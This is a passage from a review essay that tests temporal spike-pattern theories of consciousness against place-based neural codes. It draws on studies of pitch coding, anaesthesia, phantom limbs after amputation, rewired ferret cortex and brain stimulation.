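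Timing errors also build up in a loop. If each trip shifts every spike at random by about 1 ms, the typical error after n trips is √n ms. After 16 trips round the 12 ms loop, or about 190 ms, the error is 4 ms, as large as the gap between the paired spikes. If 100 neurons carry the pattern in parallel and each detector averages over their independent errors, the error after 16 trips is 0.4 ms. A workable loop therefore probably needs large groups of cells that share a pattern, and such groups should be easier to find than a single circulating spike.

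Real nervous systems contain some of the parts a recurrent circuit could use to regenerate spike patterns. *Song pattern recognition in crickets based on a delay-line and coincidence-detector mechanism* describes a cricket brain in which each sound pulse produces a direct response and a delayed one. A detector responds fully when the delayed response to one pulse coincides with the direct response to the next, so it picks out songs with the right gap between pulses. This is good evidence that brains can use delays to read timing, but the cricket's signals pass through the circuit only once instead of circulating.

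### Pitch as the best case

Hearing provides the strongest evidence that a temporal pattern can specify what a person perceives. Cariani and Baker search for a neural code by varying a sound while one perceived quality stays the same, then looking for a feature of the firing that also stays the same. For pitch, this feature is the most common interval between spikes in the auditory nerve.

The method explains why people can hear a pitch at a frequency that the sound does not contain. A 640 Hz tone whose loudness fluctuates 160 times a second has components at 480, 640 and 800 Hz, but people hear a pitch of 160 Hz. Nerve fibres tend to fire at a fixed point in the cycle of the component that drives them, so the gaps between their spikes are multiples of 2.08, 1.56 or 1.25 ms. The shortest gap that all three groups share is 6.25 ms, which is one cycle at 160 Hz. In Cariani and Baker's survey,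 pitch estimates from a few thousand spikes had errors of about half a percent, roughly as accurate as human listeners.

This code avoids two problems of the time-bin model. Measuring the gaps between spikes requires no marked starting point, and extra spikes from other neurons do no harm as long as the gaps are counted separately for each fibre.

Intervals between spikes fail to predict the small shift in pitch when one component of a sound is slightly mistuned, or the tone that people hear after certain noises. In *Temporal Correlates to Monaural Edge Pitch*, Li and Joris (2021) recorded from the auditory nerves of chinchillas while playing noise with a sharp upper or lower frequency limit, which people hear as having a pitch near that limit. The most common interval predicted this pitch poorly, but the full distribution of intervals predicted it well.

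The bigger challenge is that pitch may also be explained by place, meaning where in the inner ear a sound produces a response. In *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, Oxenham (2023) points out that a sound's frequency spectrum and its pattern of repeating intervals are mathematically equivalent, so changing one always changes the other. Experiments that try to separate place from timing have produced evidence against timing. People hear accurate pitch from components that all lie above 8,000 Hz, where nerve fibres probably cannot follow the individual cycles. They also fail to use good timing information when it arrives at the wrong place in the inner ear. Oxenham concludes that timing may be neither necessary nor sufficient for pitch.

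Computer models give some support to the other side. *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* describes networks that learned to identify pitch from a simulated auditory nerve. When the researchers blurred the simulated spike timing, the networks identified pitch less accurately and behaved less like human listeners. Oxenham replies that the networks have access to all the timing in the nerve, while the brain may not. The models show that the timing information is useful, which satisfies the information test, but they don't show whether people use it.

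None of this is evidence about awareness. The cat whose auditory nerve fibres carried the vowel's 12.5 ms intervals was under anaesthesia, so the spike pattern alone is not enough for awareness. This doesn't contradict Cariani and Baker, because the auditory nerve is not a loop that regenerates its signals.

### How far the timing survives

If patterns in global loops are the contents of awareness, timing has to survive well beyond the ear, but much of it is lost. Fibres of the auditory nerve can follow cycles up to several thousand a second, while cortical neurons can follow only a few hundred. *Cortical encoding of pitch* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of monkeys fire in time with clicks up to about 300 a second, and that a separate group signals faster clicks by firing more often.

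Buck, Dupont and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes*, compared spike patterns and spike counts as codes for sound along the auditory pathway. They played a complex random sound to ten awake mice, recorded from the midbrain, thalamus and auditory cortex, and simulated the auditory nerve. For each moment, a program found the 100 most similar stretches of a neuron's activity and averaged the sounds that accompanied them. If the code is reliable, this average should resemble the actual sound. Spike patterns worked better in the simulated nerve, but spike counts worked better in the cortex, where reconstruction failed for 18% of neurons using counts and 49% using patterns.

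About half of the cortical neurons still carried usable timing information. The mice did not have to respond to the sound, so the experiment can't show which code they relied on. Cariani and Baker also note that a limit of a few hundred cycles a second is high enough for rhythm and the pitch of human voices.

Higher sounds are a serious problem, though. A person can consciously hear a 1,000 Hz tone, whose cycles last 1 ms, but cortical neurons cannot reproduce 1 ms intervals, so the cortex must represent the tone in some other way. Cariani and Baker suggest that cortical cells might signal pitch, loudness and other qualities by firing at characteristic delays after a sound begins, but they acknowledge that the codes used far from the senses are unknown. Their case is therefore best supported for the part of the pathway that seems least involved in awareness.

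### How anaesthetics might scramble signals

Cariani and Baker describe three ways an anaesthetic could stop regeneration. It could suppress signals so that cells fire too little, or disrupt the coordination between areas. It could also scramble the signals, leaving plenty of spikes but in patterns that the loops can't reproduce. One drug could do all three.

They argue that suppression is not the whole explanation because some anaesthetics, such as chloralose, increase firing in cells thought to be critical for awareness. They cite recordings in which different anaesthetics changed how the rhythms of cortical areas line up as evidence for disrupted coordination.

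The evidence for scrambling is less direct. After a nerve fibre fires, it is briefly easier than usual to make it fire again, so spikes separated by the right gap get through more easily. Anaesthetic gases, at the concentrations used in surgery, eliminate this effect in the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg. Fibres in the brain may respond differently. If they respond in the same way, the drugs would change which spike patterns pass, but losing the advantage for certain gaps might make little difference to a signal in the cortex.

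Anaesthetics also reduce fast rhythms in recordings from large groups of cells, and scattered spike times would produce this effect. If each spike moves at random by a typical amount σ, a shared rhythm of frequency f shrinks to

exp(−2π²f²σ²)

of its original size. With σ = 5 ms, a 40 Hz rhythm falls to 45%, while a 10 Hz rhythm keeps 95%. The loss of fast rhythms is therefore what scrambling predicts, but fewer active cells or slower inhibition could cause it too, and ketamine tends to increase gamma activity.

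A simpler explanation is that the drugs interrupt the loops. *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex* reports that isoflurane affects top-down pathways more than bottom-up ones. If the return signal is too weak, a loop cannot regenerate a spike pattern, even if the signal keeps its form. That would support the regeneration hypothesis without requiring scrambling.

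### Pattern memory without awareness

People's brains respond differently when a repeated pattern of sounds suddenly changes. Cariani and Baker's rhythm model imitates this response, because a mismatch arises when the input differs from the pattern circulating in its loops. But they report that these responses also occur in some cases of sleep, coma and general anaesthesia. If circulating patterns produce the responses, loops can hold a pattern while the person is unaware of it, so regeneration is not sufficient for awareness.

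Cariani and Baker could answer that these loops are local, or that they hold the pattern too briefly to count. The responses might also need no loop, since cells that have just responded to a sound often respond less to its repetition, which makes a new sound stand out. This explanation would preserve the sufficiency claim, but delay loops would then no longer account for one of the phenomena they seemed to explain.

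Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, summarise intracranial recordings made during propofol anaesthesia. The drug suppressed responses to changes in a longer pattern at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. The loss of consciousness itself may be marked by the loss of responses outside the auditory cortex to simple changes. This would fit theories that require signals to enter wider loops, including workspace theory.

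### The rhythm-tagging test

Nobody knows the cortical code for most percepts, so Cariani and Baker propose using a stimulus whose pattern should be recognisable anywhere in the brain. Experimenters would play sounds, flash lights or tap the skin in a distinctive rhythm, at 0.5 to 10 events a second, and look for the same rhythm in the firing of different brain areas during waking, sleep and anaesthesia. Masking noise would make the rhythm hard to hear, so they could also compare trials in which an awake person did and did not perceive it.

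Researchers could use the rhythm to separate the signal from other late activity, because activity that reflects attention, arousal or preparing an answer need not follow it. This separation is difficult with waves such as the P3b. Researchers could also measure how quickly the rhythm fades after the stimulus ends. If it kept 80% of its strength on each cycle in a waking person and 40% under anaesthesia, then after three cycles 51% would remain in the waking person and 6% under anaesthesia.

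*Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* describes an experiment in which people heard four syllables a second, arranged in two-syllable phrases and four-syllable sentences. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed peaks at 4, 2 and 1 Hz, the rates of the syllables, phrases and sentences.

The results could distinguish the three kinds of anaesthetic effect. Suppression would weaken the rhythm, scrambling would distort it without necessarily reducing the number of spikes, and a loss of coordination would leave it intact in each area but make the delays between areas variable. If the rhythm persisted just as strongly and for just as long when people missed it, that would count against the regeneration hypothesis.

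A positive result would be harder to interpret. While the stimulus continues, each beat produces a new response, so an area can follow the rhythm without regenerating it. The important measurements would come after the last beat or when the experimenters omit one. Even then, a person who had heard the rhythm might silently continue it, and the persistence would then result from awareness.

The slow rhythm makes the test practical, but firing rates can easily rise and fall ten times a second, so a loop that carries only rates could reproduce the pattern. The test could therefore support the regeneration hypothesis, but it could not show that awareness depends on fine spike timing.

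### Loops that carry firing rates

Cariani and Baker present no recordings of a pattern circulating in a loop. The closest evidence they cite comes from conditioning experiments, in which single neurons kept producing a rhythm after repeated stimulation at that rhythm. The cells' own electrical properties might explain this without a loop, and the experiments did not test awareness.

Workspace theory can also explain why loops matter without relying on timing. According to a 2020 review by George Mashour, Pieter Roelfsema, Changeux and Dehaene, which Cariani and Baker quote, loops can sustain a signal, for example in working memory, and amplify it until other areas can use it. Firing rates are enough for both. Rate-based loops can also represent a 1,000 Hz tone by which cells are active, and they can fail under anaesthesia when top-down signals weaken.

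The causal test could distinguish the two kinds of loop by moving each spike at random by about 5 ms. A rate-based loop should keep going, while a loop that depends on gaps of a few milliseconds should lose its pattern, and the content should drop out of awareness or change. Cariani and Baker cite a 2020 experiment on smell that used light to change the timing of firing while keeping average rates the same, so experimenters can control timing this way in animals. They do not report any experiment that has done this in a recurrent loop while testing what the animal perceives.

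## Arguments that timing matters and location does not

Cariani and Baker's patterns circulate in particular loops, such as those between the thalamus and the cortex. Dresp-Langley and Durup go further and claim that a conscious state depends on a temporal pattern and not on where the neurons producing it are. They have no recordings of such a pattern, so they rely on general arguments about consciousness and the brain. These come down to four premises:

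1. Consciousness deals with one thing at a time and has little capacity, so it needs a mechanism that works along a single dimension, time.
2. Sensations survive when the brain's map of the body reorganises, so they cannot depend on the map.
3. Coherent rhythms accompany conscious states, whatever the brain region.
4. A code that uses only time is the simplest explanation.

All four premises could be true and the claim still false, so the argument can at most make the claim more likely. A premise supports the claim only if it describes something that would be less likely if location mattered.

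### One thing at a time

Dresp-Langley and Durup point out that most people cannot follow two ideas at once or consciously carry out two tasks together. They infer that a conscious state depends entirely on working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind. But they also accept Block's view that people experience far more than they can access. If Block is right, the limits of working memory are limits on access, and we can learn little from them about the conscious state that the model is meant to explain.

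Conscious access is limited, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimated the size of the limit. A fast typist copying a manuscript hits ten keys a second. Because English is predictable, each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 per second. Most of the paper's other examples, from laboratory reaction times to video games, fall between 5 and 50 bits per second.

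The time-bin model's 50 bits per 300 ms amount to about 170 bits per second, 17 times Zheng and Meister's typical figure of 10. At their rate, a 300 ms state would need only 3 bits, enough to choose among eight options. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls their figure contested and puts the serial stage of cognition at tens of bits per second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the 10-bit figure for conscious tasks but thinks unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Only conscious tasks matter here, and even 40 bits per second would be less than a quarter of the model's ceiling.

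Since 170 is a maximum, the gap does not refute the model. But people never come near that limit, so it cannot explain why they are slow.

Timing also does not explain why people do one thing at a time. In the model, many temporal patterns compete and only the strongest produces a conscious state. The competition makes consciousness serial, and groups of cells with a place code can compete just as well. Suppose one group responds to a face and another to a house, and each inhibits the other. Each group's activity moves towards its own input minus twice the other group's activity, and it cannot fall below zero. If the face group receives 10 units of input and the house group 8, and both start silent, the face group gets slightly ahead and its lead grows until its activity is 10 and the house group's is 0. The timing of individual spikes plays no part in this result.

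Zheng and Meister describe Xiao-Jing Wang's realistic model of this kind, which reproduces many experimental results on perceptual decisions in monkeys. It has 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex, so it is unclear why the brain does not run many of them in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about this bottleneck. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for it, but suggest that it may be a legacy of the earliest nervous systems, which steered a body that could be in only one place at a time.

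If location does not matter, it is harder to explain why only one conscious state occurs at a time. A large brain should have room for many such states at once if any suitable neurons can generate one, so the model needs a brain-wide competition to prevent this. Conscious states do occur one at a time, but we would expect that just as much if location mattered.

### Phantom limbs

After losing an arm, people often continue to feel it, sometimes painfully. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran and others reported in the 1990s that touching the face could produce feelings in the missing hand. Dresp-Langley and Durup say that this happens in about a third of these patients, some of whom have an orderly map of individual fingers on the face.

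Ramachandran's explanation, the remapping hypothesis, drew on experiments in monkeys. The primary somatosensory cortex, the touch cortex discussed earlier, contains a map of the body in which the face lies next to the hand. Michael Merzenich and others found that after a monkey lost a finger, the cells that used to respond to it began to respond to neighbouring fingers. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, these changes seemed to extend no more than 2 mm until Tim Pons and others studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm. In these monkeys, the face area appeared to have taken over the whole arm area, a distance of 10–14 mm.

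Dresp-Langley and Durup conclude that sensations survive drastic changes in the cortical map because their temporal signatures persist at a higher level. But Ramachandran's hypothesis supports a place code. If he is right, a touch on the face now activates cells in the hand area, and the person feels a hand. The feeling then corresponds to the active part of the cortex, as a place code predicts, even though the signal comes from the face.

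The evidence for remapping has also weakened. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that early studies of phantom sensations did not control for suggestion, because experimenters asked patients directly what they felt in the missing hand. In better-controlled experiments, amputees reported no more such sensations in the phantom hand than in their intact hand, and no more than people who had not lost a limb.

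They also doubt that the monkeys' cortex rewired itself. Face signals reach the hand area through the brainstem. Silencing the brainstem nucleus that normally relays signals from the hand stops the hand area from responding to the face, while silencing the face area of the cortex does not. In people with both hands, the hand area already contains some information about the face, so losing an arm may strengthen an existing weak signal.

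### Before and after an amputation

Earlier studies in people compared amputees with others who had both arms, so they could not show whether anyone's map had changed. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed three adults who were about to lose an arm. Each was scanned with fMRI twice before surgery and again three and six months after it. One was also scanned at a year and a half, and another at five years. During the scans they tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After surgery they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which all three could still vividly feel. Trying to move them activated the touch and motor cortex, but imagining the movement did not.

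The maps hardly changed. For each finger, the detailed patterns of activity before surgery and six months after it had correlations of 0.68 to 0.91, which were typical of 16 people with both arms who were scanned over the same period. The researchers also trained a program on the scans before surgery to recognise which finger a participant was moving, then tested it on each participant's last scan. It was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time, all above chance. The lowest score came from the participant scanned after five years, who had trouble moving the hand before the operation.

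The lip area did not spread into the hand area in any of the three participants. Their maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. The activity for different fingers became slightly less distinct in two participants, but this change was far smaller than the takeover that the monkey experiments suggested.

The older results may be partly due to how researchers drew the maps. They assigned each patch of cortex to whichever body part produced the strongest response there, and a missing finger cannot produce one. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which researchers numbed a person's index finger and mapped the other four. The neighbouring fingers seemed to take over the index finger's territory. But the same thing happened when the researchers used scans from before the injection and left one finger out of the comparison.

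Sensations do survive the loss of a limb, but Dresp-Langley and Durup's argument also requires the map to change while the sensations stay the same. In these three people, neither changed. Makin and Krakauer also cite a paralysed man with electrodes in the hand area of his touch cortex. Stimulating that area produced feelings in his hand, although signals from the hand no longer reached his brain.

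### Disagreement over the amputation study

Askham (2025) interviewed the neuroscientist Ben Godde for *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, and Godde raised three objections. First, the participants moved body parts instead of having them touched, so signals from motor areas may have produced the stable maps, and maps based on touch might still change. He also counts the strengthening of existing connections as a form of reorganisation. Finally, the participants' arms were already injured, so their maps may have changed before the first scan.

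Tamar Makin, who led the study, replied that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so a shift in the lip area should have shown up. Her reply answers the first objection for the lips but not for the hand, which can't be touched after amputation. The third objection is less persuasive because the participants' hand activity before surgery was normal compared with the control group, although one participant had less distinct finger patterns.

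Outside reactions were mostly favourable. In Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable*, the neuroengineer Giacomo Valle says that the study settles the debate, while Solaiman Shokur says that it contradicts the accepted view "to some extent". There is still some evidence of change. *Fine-Grained Mapping of Cortical Somatotopies in Chronic Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* notes that finger maps persist in amputees but cites studies in which the hand area also responded to the lips or the remaining hand. Schone and colleagues mention remapping in children.

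*Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports on a few paralysed patients whose surgeons reattached an elbow muscle so that it could produce a hand grip. As the patients learned to use the grip, the associated brain activity moved from the elbow area towards the hand area. If the finding holds up in more patients, it shows that adult brain maps can shift. But here too, activity serving the hand ended up nearer the hand area, so the finding doesn't support a neural code that ignores location.

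Phantom pain does not support the premise either. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz et al., 2015) found that phantom pain was independent of remapping. According to the University of Cambridge, one of the three participants in the new study had surgery that connected the cut nerves to new muscle or skin, and she no longer has pain. The other two had standard surgery and still do. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the pain may depend on signals from the cut nerves and not only on something stored in the brain.

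### Rhythms in every region

The third premise depends on John's finding that a measure of coherence changed as sedation deepened, whichever anaesthetic doctors used. Deep sleep and ketamine already provide evidence against a close link between fast rhythms and consciousness, but we can assume for the sake of argument that the link is perfect.

A rhythm that marks every conscious state cannot distinguish one state from another, so it could be at most a general condition for being conscious, whereas Dresp-Langley and Durup want each state to have its own pattern. Coherence is also a relation between regions, so researchers have to compare signals from different places to measure it. A measure could work in every patient because the same thalamic and brainstem structures keep everyone's cortex awake. In that case, a rhythm found throughout the cortex would depend on a few particular places.

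Phase locking at 40 Hz across the brain also fits a theory based on synchrony and a particular frequency better than it fits the time-bin code, which needs neither. Dresp-Langley and Durup could argue that the rhythm comes from signals circulating in the long-distance loops of their model, but synchronised input from the thalamus would also produce it.

### A simpler theory or a cheaper brain

Dresp-Langley and Durup appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should use as few mechanisms as possible. They also say that their model shows how a brain could generate conscious states using the fewest neural resources. These are different claims, because the simplicity of a theory does not determine the efficiency of the brain it describes.

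Occam's razor helps to choose between theories that explain the same facts. A place code already accounts for much of what is known about perception, and the time-bin model keeps it for unconscious processing. The model then adds dedicated circuits, a way to remove information about place, a threshold and some link between each pattern and what the person is conscious of. A brain with both codes and a way to convert one into the other is more complicated than a brain with only a place code, even though a one-dimensional code sounds simple.

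The argument that coding by location takes too many neurons and synapses is weak, because the brain does not seem to be short of either. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than one. The human prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Spikes use energy, so a code that carried more information per spike might still be worthwhile, but that would favour using timing in addition to location rather than instead of it.

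Another advantage, according to Dresp-Langley and Durup, is that if some of the cells died, others elsewhere could produce the same pattern. But vision does not work this way. Zheng and Meister note that a small stroke in the visual cortex can abolish sight in part of the visual field, and other areas do not restore it.

### Colour, motion and local damage

Local brain damage can remove one aspect of experience and leave the rest. In 1983 Josef Zihl and others described a woman, known as L.M., who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain around V5. When she poured tea, the liquid looked frozen, and she could not tell when to stop. She could still see colours and recognise objects. Other patients lose colour vision after damage to the underside of the occipital lobe and describe a world in shades of grey. If the damage is on one side, they may lose colour in only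 half of the visual field.

These cases are strong evidence that the contents of experience depend on particular places in the brain. If V5 merely produced a temporal pattern that other neurons could also generate, L.M. should eventually have recovered, but her impairment lasted for years. Lesions are rarely confined to one area, and most patients with such damage have other impairments as well. Even so, if location doesn't matter, it is hard to explain how someone could lose one quality of experience and keep others.

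Dresp-Langley and Durup can reply that L.M. was still conscious. Their model separates the conscious state from its contents, and she lost a kind of content. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model irrelevant to the comparison between seen and missed stimuli, in which the person is conscious throughout and only the content changes.

Evidence about the state of being conscious also points towards location, though less clearly. Damage to a small part of the upper brainstem can cause a coma, but the brainstem may only keep the rest of the brain awake. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a better test. It contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, which shows that having many neurons is not enough. Dresp-Langley and Durup could answer that the cerebellum lacks the long-distance loops their model requires. The model would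 then depend on how neurons connect, which differs between parts of the brain, so location would matter.

### Stimulating particular areas

Stimulating the brain can also add an experience. In 2008 Michael Beauchamp and others stimulated a colour-sensitive site in a patient's visual cortex, and the patient saw blue, the colour the site responded to most. A magnetic pulse over V5 makes a person see moving spots, and current in the touch cortex makes a person feel something in the matching part of the body.

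In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome found a similar effect in monkeys trained to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they applied a weak current to a cluster of cells in the motion area that responded most to one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. The monkeys' choices are not experiences, but together with the human reports they suggest that which cells are active affects what a subject perceives.

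### Ferrets with visual signals in auditory cortex

The best evidence that a brain area's role is not fixed comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and others operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally sends sound signals to the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer describe how, in the adult animals, cells in the auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of these cells preferred lines at particular angles, as in the visual cortex, and the connections between cells had also become more like those found there.

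In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to make one response to a sound and another to a light that the normal side processed, then showed them a light that only the rewired side could process well. The ferrets made the response they had learned for light. Damaging the normal visual pathway on the rewired side had little effect on this response, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely impaired their response to light.

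The ferrets apparently treated activity in their auditory cortex as light. They might instead have learned to make the "light" response to anything that was not a sound. Detecting a light also does not require the newly formed preference for angles. Makin and Krakauer think that the auditory cortex could process visual signals because all primary sensory areas carry out similar operations, but they doubt that the prefrontal cortex could have done so.

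Even on the strongest interpretation, the ferret experiment does not support a purely temporal code. The visual signals had to reach a particular place, and destroying it impaired the behaviour. The new map of angles is also a place code. Signals from the eye differ from those from the ear both in timing and in which fibres are active together, and the experiment did not separate these two differences.

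### Dominance and deference

In 2003 the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë proposed a distinction that helps to compare the ferret experiments with cases of phantom limbs. When a cortical area starts to receive signals from a new source, the resulting experience may keep the character usual for the area, which they called cortical dominance, or take on the character usual for the new source, which they called cortical deference.

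If a touch on the face does produce a feeling in a missing hand, the hand area is dominant. The ferrets seem to show deference, because their auditory cortex produced behaviour appropriate to light. Blind people who read Braille are a possible human example of deference, because reading with their fingers activates parts of the visual cortex, but they feel touch and do not see anything.

Hurley and Noë thought that deference depends on how the new signals change when a person moves. A Braille reader controls the signals by moving a finger, in a way characteristic of touch. Hurley and Noë's explanation therefore does not rely on a temporal pattern of spikes, though timing would be part of the relation between movement and sensation.

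The Braille example is less secure than it was. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' errors. But these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch cortex did, which is odd if the touch cortex still does most of the processing, and the effects of a pulse can spread. Makin and Krakauer think much of the activity is in areas that also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. Children who had cataracts removed as late as the age of 12 could perceive some things immediately, so their visual cortex had not lost its role.

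In deaf cats, cooling one higher auditory area almost eliminated the ability to locate objects by sight on the side opposite the cooled area. In hearing cats, cooling the same area disrupted the ability to locate sounds but not sights. The area was still used to locate things in the deaf cats, but with information from a different sense. This suggests that a cortical area's location limits what it can compute, while its inputs affect which sense it serves. If so, deference shows that an area's role can change within limits, not that the area is irrelevant.

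### One pattern played into two places

Replaying a spike pattern in a different group of neurons can also test what determines the content of a sensation. Suppose researchers record the spikes in part of the hand area while a person feels a tap on the thumb, then replay them in the lip area. The person will feel something on the lip if place specifies the content, or a tap on the thumb if the temporal pattern does. If the pattern is only a trigger, as Dresp-Langley and Durup's postulates imply, their model does not predict what the person will feel.

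Surgeons have already done a crude version of this experiment. Similar trains of electrical pulses produce a flash, a colour or a touch, depending on where in the brain they are applied. The pulses do not copy natural firing, but the results make it very likely that the hand area's firing pattern, replayed in the lip area, would be felt on the lip. Cells in the two areas connect to different neurons, so the same pattern would reach the rest of the brain through different connections. Timing within an area can still affect what people experience, as when flickering black and white makes them see colours.

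We would learn less about the trigger from this result, because the patients in stimulation experiments are already awake and the pulses add a content to an existing conscious state. To test whether a pattern can create that state, researchers would have to deliver it to an unconscious person's brain, first in one place and then in another. The closest experiments partly restored consciousness by stimulating the central thalamus, which researchers chose because of its connections.

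If the person could control the replayed pattern by moving the thumb, Hurley and Noë's account suggests that after months of practice it might come to feel like the thumb. This would be deference, but it would come from learning, and the original pattern alone would not have produced the feeling.

### Other kinds of brain

Dresp-Langley and Durup also infer that very different brains could share a temporal code. They draw on the philosopher David Lewis and on multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can amount to the same mental state. Two creatures could both be in pain, for example, even if their nervous systems had little in common. They think this allows other species to have conscious states equivalent but not identical to ours, though they are uncertain what those states would feel like. They also ask about Martians and robots.

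Even if different brains can produce the same experience with different structures, it doesn't follow that location is unimportant within one brain. A bird and a human might see red using different structures, while each depends on a particular part of its own brain. Similarly, clocks can show the time with hands or with digits, but that doesn't mean any part of a particular clock can show the time.

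Multiple realizability is also a problem for the view that a conscious state requires a particular temporal code. Lewis imagined a Martian with no neurons, whose pain consists of fluid inflating small cavities in its feet. He counted this state as pain because it has the right causes and effects, such as resulting from injury and making the Martian try to escape. If Lewis is right that such a creature could be in pain, then neither a particular pattern of spikes nor a particular place in the brain is necessary for pain.
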